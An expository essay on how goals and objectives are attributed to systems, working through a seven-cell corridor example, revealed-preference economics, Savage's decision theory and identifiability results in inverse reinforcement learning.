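# Choosing among competing descriptions of what a system is optimizing

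## What it takes to say that a system has a goal

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining or predicting what a system does by naming something it is trying to bring about. People constantly attribute goals to each other and to animals, companies, thermostats and computer programs. Philosophy, psychology, economics and machine learning all have theories of how to do this, and all face the same difficulty, which is that a record of behavior fits more than one goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that researchers still have no established method for attributing goals reliably. The related term "optimization" also lacks an agreed meaning, according to Dovetail's *Optimization*, a terminology page for the theoretical study of agents. In what follows, an objective is a function that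 ranks or scores outcomes, and a goal is an objective that somebody attributes to a system.

A very small case already shows the difficulty. A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a wall at each end and a coin in cell 6. An agent starts in cell 2 and makes four moves, each one left or right. A move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent goes right every time and finishes in cell 6, at the coin. At least five descriptions fit:

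- (a) It wants the coin.
- (b) It wants to be as far right as possible.
- (c) It wants to be in cell 6.
- (d) It has a fixed habit of moving right.
- (e) It wants to avoid the coin and always picks the worst move for that end.

Description (e) predicts the four moves exactly as well as (a) does, even though it seems absurd, so we need an assumption beyond the moves themselves to rule it out.

In real experiments too, several goals can fit the same behavior equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent could succeed on those levels by heading for the coin, for the wall or just to the right, so nobody can tell from its success in training which of these it learned to do.

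Anyone who picks one of the five descriptions makes four choices, often without noticing. They decide what to count as the behavior, which objectives to consider and over which variables, how a goal leads to moves, and which rule to use to choose among the candidates.

### What counts as the behavior

The corridor is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states (here the seven cells), a set of actions (left and right), a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The first three describe the world, and the reward is the part in dispute.

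The four observed moves form a single run, or trajectory. A policy, by contrast, specifies what the agent would do in every state. For the corridor, a policy without randomness is a table with seven entries, each left or right, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such policies. The run fills in the entries for cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 but leaves cells 0, 1 and 6 blank, so eight policies are consistent with it. One goes right in every cell. Under another, an agent that started in cell 1 would move left to cell 0 and stay there.

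Researchers often estimate a policy by collecting more runs. Arghal and colleagues ran a language-model agent ten times on each of their grids, which had the same wall rule as the corridor, and used the frequency of each action as their estimate. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define their measure for a policy and note that an average over recorded runs estimates it without bias. But an agent that starts in cell 2 and always goes right never visits cells 0 and 1, so even a thousand more runs from the same start would leave the policy's entries for those cells blank.

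Suppose someone fills them in anyway and finds that the agent moves right in all seven cells. All five descriptions fit this behavior, because each prescribes moving right in every cell of this corridor. To narrow them down, the observer has to count the agent's policies in several environments as its behavior. With the coin in cell 0, an agent that wants the coin moves left from cell 2, and so does an agent that wants to avoid the coin but always picks the worst move. The other three descriptions still predict a move to the right. No placement of the coin will separate (a) from (e).

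*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* has a cleaner example of why the range of environments matters. One tic-tac-toe program searches ahead for the best move under the rules, and another looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly while the table plays terribly. Whether the two programs behave the same way depends on whether the environments considered include the reversed game.

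Counting more environments requires the observer to be able to set them up and to assume that the agent keeps the same goal in all of them. According to Arghal and colleagues, such experiments could in principle identify a goal if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can design the environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

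### Which objectives, over which variables

In the original corridor, being at the coin, being in cell 6 and being as far right as possible are the same event. An objective that scores only cell numbers can express (b) and (c), but it cannot express (a) because it stays the same when somebody moves the coin. An objective that scores moves, with one point for every step right, turns the habit (d) into a goal. An observer who allows such objectives treats wanting to move right and merely doing so as the same thing.

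There are many candidates even when we use only cell numbers. Dovetail calls something an optimizing system when its trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, so the result depends heavily on which ordering is given. The seven cells have 5,040 strict rankings. In 42 of them, the path 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 goes up at every step, and 12 of those 42 put cell 0 or cell 1 at the top, above the cell where the agent stopped.

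Objectives over whole histories are even more permissive. One of them assigns 1 to the exact run that took place and 0 to every other run. This is a trivial goal, an objective written to fit whatever the system did, and every system has one. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler has wasted $150 if only locations matter, but not if the objective is over histories, because it can then value the round trip itself.

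Allowing only objectives over snapshots of the world would be too strict a repair, as the same essay explains. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and no single snapshot shows whether they succeeded. The essay's author later lost confidence in its two formal definitions of coherence but stood by the broad argument. The book example does not depend on those definitions, and it seems right, because a ban on objectives over histories would exclude ordinary human goals along with the trivial ones.

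It can also be unclear how specifically to describe a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what a mouse wants when it runs toward cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, now or later, all of it or only the protein. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one condition added. The corridor agent reached the coin, reached it within four moves, and reached it from the left, and the run gives no basis for choosing one of these as the proper description of its goal.

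They also describe a maze with no cheese in it. Since no action brings the mouse closer to cheese, every policy is optimal for getting it, and even a mouse wandering at random fits the goal perfectly. Likewise, if the coin is removed from the corridor, every policy is optimal for (a). MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure avoids this problem by giving a score of zero to any objective the system cannot affect.

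Experimenters usually choose the candidates by hand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked which of three marked spots each figure was heading for. Their models of the viewers' reasoning differed in the goals they allowed: a single fixed goal, a goal that could change midway, or a goal with a subgoal on the way. In the first experiment, with 16 participants, the model with changeable goals matched people's judgments best. Allowing changeable goals in the corridor example adds another candidate, an agent that set out for cell 4 and then changed its mind.

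### How a goal turns into moves

A reward function is an objective that scores each step. For description (c), a step earns 1 if it ends in cell 6 and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction, γ, of the step before. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent keeps moving after the four observed moves. If it always goes right from cell 2, it earns 1 on the fourth step and every step after that, as it presses against the wall. The sum is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. If it takes one step left before going right, it arrives two steps later and the sum drops to 5.90. Without discounting, both sums are infinite, so the reward function doesn't favor the faster route.

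Something still has to connect the reward to the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the planner: a rule, rational or not, that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. A perfectly rational planner, fed the cell-6 reward, goes right in every cell. Few real agents are that reliable, so many researchers assume a Boltzmann-rational planner instead, which chooses better actions more often:

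P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

Here the value of an action is the discounted sum of rewards the agent would collect by taking it and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses the action with the higher value. In cell 2 the values are 7.29 for right and 5.90 for left. With β = 1, the agent goes right there with probability 0.80 and makes all four moves right with probability 0.49. The probability of making all four moves right rises to 0.97 with β = 3 and falls to 1/16 with β = 0, when the agent is equally likely to go left or right at every step.

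Descriptions (d) and (e) fit the behavior because of the planners they assume. In (d), the habit, the planner returns "always right" whatever the reward is, so the reward could just as well be for reaching cell 0. In (e), the coin reward and the rational planner both have their signs flipped. The two minus signs cancel, leaving the same policy as (a). MacDermott and colleagues accept a version of this ambiguity in their measure, which gives the same score to a policy that does as well as possible by an objective and one that does as badly as possible. They mention that a sign would distinguish the two, but leave it out for simplicity.

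### Which rule picks the winner

The most common rule compares hypotheses by prior and likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observed moves if the hypothesis is true. The prior is the hypothesis's probability before anyone saw the moves. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and Baker and colleagues apply it directly to goals:

P(goal | actions, environment) is proportional to P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

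Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and wants to be either in cell 6 or in cell 0. The four moves have a probability of 0.49 if it wants cell 6 and about 0.0012 if it wants cell 0. The moves are therefore evidence for cell 6 by roughly 400 to 1, which only a very lopsided prior could outweigh, so behavior does carry information about goals. But the moves are exactly as probable if the agent wants the coin as if it wants cell 6, so they don't change the observer's relative confidence in those two goals.

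*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explanations of a system as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with explanations of it as an agent, which optimizes a function. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half, then divides that probability among the explanations of that kind.

In the corridor, let the devices be the 128 tables, with equal shares. Eight of them fit the run, so devices as a group give it a probability of 8/128, or 1/16. Let the agents be seven perfectly rational ones, each wanting to be in a different cell, also with equal shares. The agent that wants cell 6 always makes the four moves. The one that wants cell 5 makes them half the time, because it has to leave that cell after reaching it and is equally likely to step either way. The other five never make them. Agents as a group therefore give the run a probability of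 3/14, so the run favors agents over devices by about 3.4 to 1.

An observer might object that "always right" is far simpler than most tables and deserves more than 1/128. If it gets half of the devices' share and the other half is spread evenly over all 128 tables, the probability of the run given a device rises to 0.53, and devices are favored by about 2.5 to 1. The four moves are the same in both calculations, so the result changed only because the tables were weighted differently.

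A less arbitrary way to favor simplicity is to use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A sequence of a thousand moves to the right has a short program, "print R a thousand times", but a thousand moves chosen by coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of the moves. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior of this sort, which halves a device's weight for every extra bit in its description.

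But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every description's complexity by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which a favored description has the code "0". In a seven-cell corridor, where every description is only a few words long, the choice of language can easily outweigh all the evidence from the agent's behavior.

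People also disagree about whether a goal is a useful description of a system or a fact about its mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes the first view, holding that treating a system as a rational agent is justified when it helps predict what the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system. Filan takes the second view in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, where agency is a mechanical fact about a system's workings, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) also treats being an optimizer as a property of internal structure. In the corridor, someone with the first view can choose between "wants to be as far right as possible" and "always moves right" by asking which predicts the agent's behavior better with less effort. Someone with the second would want to look inside the agent to see whether it compares moves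 before making them.

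## What choices reveal about preferences

Economists were inferring objectives from behavior decades before machine-learning researchers did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer that starts from purchases instead of feelings. If a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when another costs no more, the buyer has revealed a preference for the first. Economists then ask whether a set of purchases could come from someone maximizing a utility function, an objective that assigns each bundle a number, and how much they can infer about that function from the purchases.

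### Which purchases a utility function can explain

Suppose a shop sells bread and cheese. On Monday bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and a buyer takes one unit of bread and two of cheese, written (1,2). This costs 5, while (2,1) would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes (2,1), which again costs 5, while (1,2) would have cost 4.

If more is always better, no utility function explains both purchases. On Monday the buyer could have afforded (3,1), which is better than (2,1) because it has one more unit of bread, but chose (1,2). So (1,2) must rank above (2,1). The same reasoning applied to Tuesday's purchase gives the opposite ranking.

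The condition that more is better is essential. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could choose any of them. A reward of zero in every cell of the corridor likewise fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal.

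Samuelson's original condition, the weak axiom, rules out direct reversals like the one above. But it still allows longer cycles, in which A is revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, show that a buyer who satisfies only the weak axiom can be described with a separate "local" utility function for each pairwise choice. The usual methods may then recover little about the buyer's preferences.

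The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of purchases, however long, in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last was bought when the first was strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that utility maximization requires nothing more of a finite set of purchases. If the purchases satisfy GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains them. (Concave means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding weighted average of their values.) Assuming continuity and concavity therefore adds nothing that could be tested with purchase data.

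The proof also gives a recipe for the function. For each purchase t, with prices pₜ and bundle xₜ, find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

Here pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle xₛ would have cost than xₜ at the prices of purchase t. Suitable numbers uₜ and λₜ exist exactly when GARP holds. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) across all purchases t.

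This recipe makes it easy to see how much remains open. Suppose the buyer had instead taken (2,1) on Monday and (1,2) on Tuesday, spending 4 each time. The other bundle would have cost 5, so neither purchase reveals how the two compare. With both λs set to 1, the utility of b units of bread and c of cheese is the smaller of

u₁ + b + 2c − 4 and u₂ + 2b + c − 4

If u₁ = u₂ = 0, the buyer is indifferent between (2,1) and (1,2). If u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, the buyer prefers (2,1), and if u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, the buyer prefers (1,2). All three functions explain both purchases. So does the cube of any of them, since only the order of a function's values matters.

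Some comparisons are settled, though. On Monday the buyer could have bought (0,2) for 4 but chose (2,1), so every utility function that fits must rank (2,1) at least as high as (0,2). *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) uses this in its method for comparing a consumer's welfare, which relies on a robust preference relation worked out from the data.

One way to allow for buyers' mistakes, which also goes back to Afriat, is to treat a bundle as revealed worse only if it cost less than some fraction of what the buyer spent. In the first example, the buyer spent 5 and passed up a bundle costing 4, so the contradiction disappears once the fraction falls to 0.8. How far the fraction must fall to remove the contradictions measures how far the buyer is from consistency. But according to the same paper, minimizing the standard measures of error usually doesn't produce a best-fitting utility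 function, so knowing that a buyer is nearly consistent isn't enough to know what they nearly maximize.

### What counts as the same option

We can also make the inconsistent buyer's choices consistent by including prices in our description of the bundles. On both days the buyer took two units of the more expensive good and one of the cheaper good. If the buyer wanted to impress the neighbors with expensive food, the options each day were "two of the more expensive good and one of the cheaper" and the reverse, and the buyer chose the first both times.

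The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura discuss one of his examples in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008). A dinner guest who sees a single apple left in the basket politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses the guest's preference between an apple and nothing.

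Someone who takes an apple when two are left but declines the last one violates contraction consistency, a standard requirement that an option chosen from a large menu should also be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. But taking the last apple is rude, and taking one of two is not. If we list these as different options, the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one, so the requirement doesn't apply and the choices are no longer inconsistent.

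Bossert and Suzumura prefer to leave the options as they are and add the norm separately, as a list of which options are forbidden on each menu. The guest can then prefer apples to nothing throughout and choose the best permitted option. For any given norm, they work out exactly which patterns of choice some preference can explain. But their method allows any norm that permits at least one option on each menu, so an observer who made up the norm afterwards could fit any choices at all by forbidding everything the guest didn't take.

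In Sen's other example, somebody accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but decides to stay home on learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. The person learns something about the house from the menu of options. They may always have preferred tea in a drug-free house to staying home, and staying home to tea in a house with cocaine. If so, their preferences stayed the same while their beliefs about the house changed.

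These redescriptions are sensible, but it is hard to know where to stop. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescriptions save the axioms only trivially, by leaving them nothing to apply to. Philosophers have proposed rules for when to split one outcome into two. John Broome would split an outcome only if it is rational to prefer one of the two to the other, while a rule drawn from James Dreier's work depends on whether the agent actually has such a preference. Baccelli and Mongin favor the second rule, because a motive that would make sense of someone's choices may not be the motive they had. Dreier suggests asking the person. Both rules require information that the choices alone don't provide.

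Redescription can also fail when someone works out the details. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in choice 1 and the gamble on 500 in choice 2. Someone who maximizes expected utility (the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) can't strictly prefer both, because choice 2 only replaces an 89% chance of 100 with an 89% chance of nothing in each option of choice 1. That changes the expected utilities of both options by the same amount.

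A popular defense is that winning nothing is worse when you could have had 100 for certain, so "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome. Baccelli and Mongin reply that regret should then count everywhere, including for someone who takes the certain 100 and finds they would have won 500. When they apply existing theories of regret and disappointment to the whole problem, they can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. So an observer who adds a motive has much less freedom if they must apply it consistently than if they can attach it to a single awkward outcome.

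### Utility over whole histories

The same issue is central to an argument about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that no taste in pizza toppings is wrong, then asks what is wrong with circular preferences. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onion, and another to swap onion for mushroom. They can end up with their original pizza and three cents poorer. Some people have concluded from arguments like this, called coherence arguments, that a highly capable AI would maximize expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous.

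Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the last step doesn't follow. Grace (2021) restates his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. Shah argues that even a creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a trivial goal over whole histories that rewards exactly those twitches. Since every system has such a goal, we can't infer anything about what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

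This takes Sen's point to its limit. If each option includes the whole history leading up to it, no option comes up twice. The pizza customer may have wanted to own all three in turn, like the traveler who paid for a round trip. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an earlier essay by Shah, therefore doesn't count "follow this particular policy" as a goal, though Shah admits to having no theory of where to draw the line.

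Grace's main reply is that coherence depends on how an agent's behavior fits its internal preferences and beliefs. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. If the program wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weights these differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This holds even though an observer could explain its choices by supposing that it wanted exactly this sequence.

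Grace also thinks we can partly predict how a creature's preferences will change as it becomes more coherent. If it will trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one elaborate sequence of trades. Becoming more coherent would then usually make it less wasteful and better at getting what it already wanted. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that the arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

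Another defense appeals to where agents come from. Designers want systems that get results, and a system that spends resources going in circles will tend to lose to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to doubt that we will meet many agents whose goal is to twitch, but it rests on facts about design and competition. Shah would accept that argument, and objected only to drawing the conclusion from the theorems alone.

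People often cite theorems as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy (roughly, one it could have improved on without giving anything up). *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorems exist. The classic results instead assume that preferences obey certain axioms, and then show that a utility function can represent them.

I find no conflict between Shah's claim and Grace's once we separate the questions they answer.

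Shah asks what an observer can conclude from behavior, while Grace asks what happens to an agent whose preferences conflict. Her answer doesn't help the observer, who would first have to find out what the agent's preferences are.

### Trading beliefs against desires

An agent's beliefs make it harder to infer its preferences from its choices. If the coin is in cell 0 of the corridor and the agent goes right, the agent may not want the coin, or it may want the coin but think the coin is in cell 6. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) draw on the philosopher Daniel Hausman to describe a circular problem. We can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we know its beliefs, and we can infer its beliefs only if we know something about what it values.

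To see how exact the trade-off is, put the agent in cell 3, hide the coin at one end, and give it time to reach only one of them. Here are two agents it might be:

| | Probability coin is at right end | Probability coin is at left end | Value of finding it at right end | Value of finding it at left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

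For both agents, going right has an expected value of 1 and going left has an expected value of 1/2. The first goes right because it likes that end better, and the second because it thinks the coin is probably there. They would also agree about every other gamble on the coin's location, provided its payoffs are scaled in the same way. Only the product of probability and value affects the choice, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change what an agent chooses.

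Leonard Savage's 1954 theory seems to avoid this problem. Savage starts with an agent's preferences between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, they rank acts by expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Choices would then reveal both the agent's beliefs, as probabilities, and its desires, as utilities.

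But the probabilities are unique only because the theory gives each consequence the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, we can replace the probabilities p(s) with any others, q(s), that are positive for the same states, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

new utility of c in state s = u(c) × p(s) / q(s)

Multiplying by q(s) gives back p(s) × u(c), so every act keeps its expected utility. Economists call a utility that varies in this way state-dependent. Such utilities are common. For example, an umbrella is worth more in the rain. If we treat finding the coin as the same consequence at either end, Savage's method assigns the first agent probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, even though the agent thinks the two ends are equally likely.

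We could redescribe the consequences again, as "finding the coin at the right end" and "finding the coin at the left end". But Savage's theory requires preferences over acts that pair any consequence with any state. One such act would have the agent find the coin at the left end when the coin is at the right end. It's hard to see what choice could reveal a preference about that act.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that even the probabilities are optional. Take an agent that maximizes expected utility with probabilities p, and describe its degrees of belief instead by b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. Under this description, its beliefs are 7 for the right end and 4 for the left. These don't behave like probabilities, even after rescaling, because they add up to 11 when certainty is 10. Yet if the agent weights each utility by b − 1, it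 ranks every act as before. Its preferences therefore can't show that its beliefs obey the laws of probability, though we may well prefer the usual description because it is simpler.

McGregor and colleagues note that, once the form of the representation is fixed, the classic theorems limit the alternatives to a family related by fairly simple transformations. Their own framework starts from behavior alone and leaves open both the goal and the environment the agent believes it is in, so the descriptions that fit can differ much more deeply.

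### Are preferences anything more than choices?

Whether it matters which description we choose depends on what a preference is. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the traditional economist's view that saying somebody maximizes a utility function describes their choices and makes no claim about what goes on in their head. Their best argument is that economists want to explain and predict choices, such as how purchases respond to prices, and two models that agree about every choice do this equally well. A brain scan showing that shoppers never calculate utilities would not refute such a model, because it describes only what they choose.

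This view fits Afriat's theorem. The function built from the smallest of several values is a convenient summary of the purchases, and no one assumes the buyer uses it to decide. The view also resolves the case of the two agents in the corridor, because it holds that if they would make all the same choices, there is no further fact about which one we have.

Hausman holds that preferences are mental states, specifically comparative evaluations that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. The invitation to tea shows why this view is attractive. We understand the guest's change of plan because we take their preferences to be the same before and after the news about the cocaine. If preferences were only summaries of choices from menus, we would have two different choices to record and no reason to expect the second. Grace similarly describes two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy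 to be there and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), add that choices can be evidence for preferences without being the preferences themselves. Physicists learn about electrons from their effects on instruments, but don't conclude that electrons are just summaries of instrument readings. This seems a good answer to Gul and Pesendorfer's argument about evidence. Economists can keep using only choices as data and still take their theories to be about something that produces those choices.

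Defenders of Gul and Pesendorfer's view could reply to the tea example that beliefs also summarize choices, as in Savage's theory, so a change of belief needn't involve anything mental. But the corridor example shows how much this reply depends on assuming that utility is the same in every state. Watching the agents learn doesn't help either. Suppose both hear a sound that is four times as likely if the coin is on the right. The first agent's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and since it values the right end twice as much, it now favors going right by 8 to 1. The second agent's odds go from 2:1 to 8:1, so it also favors going right by 8 to 1. As long as they interpret new evidence in the same way, they will always make the same choices. If Hausman, Dietrich and List are right that the two agents differ, we would need another way to find out which is which, such as asking them or examining how they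 work.

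## Reward functions that fit the same behavior equally well

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of the economists' problem. An observer starts with a policy, or with runs of one, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which is used to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function. To work backwards, the observer has to assume some planner. Even if the observer knows which planner the agent uses, which is rarely true with people, the reward is still hard to identify.

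In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed three algorithms for inferring a perfectly rational agent's reward function from its behavior. They called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. These always include the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed.

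Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which rewards make a given behavior optimal. Suppose the corridor agent always goes right, and let W(k) be the discounted sum it collects from the moment it arrives in cell k, including the reward for arriving. Going right everywhere is optimal exactly when, in each cell, moving right leads to a cell with at least as high a W as moving left does. If each move that ends in cell 6 earns 1 and γ = 0.9, W rises with each cell, from 5.31 in cell 0 to 10 in cell 6, so the condition holds.

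But we can change this reward a good deal before the condition fails. If each move that ends in cell 0 also earns 0.5, W(0) rises to 5.81, still below W(1) at 5.90. An agent rewarded half as much for reaching cell 0 as for reaching cell 6 would therefore leave cell 0 immediately, just like an agent that gets no reward for reaching it. Adding any two rewards that satisfy the condition, or multiplying one by any positive number, also gives a reward that satisfies it.

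### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function are safe in every environment. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from s to s′, add the discounted potential of the new state and subtract the potential of the old one:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This never alters which policies are optimal, because it changes every policy's discounted sum by the same amount from a given starting point. When an agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3 and then to cell 4, the first move adds 0.9Φ(3) − Φ(2) to the discounted sum. The second move happens one step later, so it adds 0.9 × (0.9Φ(4) − Φ(3)), and the two terms with Φ(3) cancel. The same cancellation happens at each later step, and the one term left over at the end shrinks toward zero as the run goes on. The total change is therefore −Φ(2), whatever the agent does after leaving cell 2.

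Now let the potential of each cell be its number. The reward of 1 for each move that ends in cell 6 becomes:

| Cell | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

Going right from cell 2 earns 5.29 under the reward in this table, compared with 7.29 under the original. Taking one step left first earns 3.90 instead of 5.90, so the detour lowers the total by 1.39 under both rewards. Anyone reading this table would probably conclude that the agent likes going right and hates going left, although the original reward depended only on cell 6.

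The table can mislead us even more if we remove the original reward for reaching cell 6. Only the entries for moving right from cells 5 and 6 change, to 0.4 and −0.6. The result is a shaped version of the zero reward, so every policy earns exactly −2 from cell 2, even though the agent still seems to prefer moving right until it reaches the wall. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever does as well as one that heads for the wall.

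Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number both preserve the optimal policies, and that any other kind of change can lead to suboptimal policies unless we know more about the environment. When we know the environment, many more changes preserve the optimal policies, so many more rewards fit the same behavior.

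### What each kind of data leaves open

Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even perfect information about optimal behavior doesn't identify the reward. But some kinds of data narrow it down much further than others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward can't be detected even with unlimited data of each kind. Some of their results are below, excluding rewards for impossible moves, which no data reveal.

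| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | Potential shaping, and redistribution between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
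| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of a run | None |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of a run | Multiplying by a positive number, and in some environments many other changes that preserve the order of single-step rewards |

Here, an optimal policy reveals the least about how much the agent values anything. Suppose the reward for moving right is always 0, while the reward for moving left is −1 in cell 3, −1,000 in cell 4 and some other negative number in each of the other cells. Going right everywhere is the only optimal policy, even though the agent gets no reward for reaching cell 6. The data rule out a reward of zero everywhere only because Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes each optimal action some of the time, so an indifferent agent would sometimes go left.

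A Boltzmann-rational agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, so its mistakes give us information about its reward function. With β = 1, an agent that gets 1 for each move that ends in cell 6 goes left 20% of the time in cell 2 and 13% of the time in cell 5. An agent whose reward is the number of the cell it moves to, one way to formalize "as far right as possible", goes left only 0.05% of the time in cell 2 but 5% of the time in cell 5. The first agent goes left less often as it approaches the wall and the second more often, so we could tell descriptions (b) and (c) apart without moving anything in the corridor. We still couldn't tell the cell-6 reward from its shaped version, because any given mistake loses the same amount of reward under both.

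The redistribution in the table matters when an action can have more than one outcome. We can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the agent's behavior, as long as the probability-weighted average stays the same. The agent chooses the action, not the outcome, so its choices depend only on this average.

Noise also helps distinguish reward functions when the data are a judge's preferences between two stretches of behavior. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational judge with β = 1 compares moving from cell 2 to cell 3 with doing nothing. The judge prefers the move half the time under the original reward, where it is worth 0, and 67% of the time under the shaped reward, where it is worth 0.7. Comparing whole runs that start in cell 2 would not reveal this difference, because shaping subtracts 2 from the return of every such run.

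A judge who never makes mistakes tells us less than a noisy one, because the answers only rank the outcomes. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain and another has an even chance of earning 3 or nothing, after which the run ends. The gamble is better on average. If we replace the 3 with 1.5, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the certain 1 is now better. The advantage of noisy judgments depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on asking the same question enough times to measure how often the judge gives each answer.

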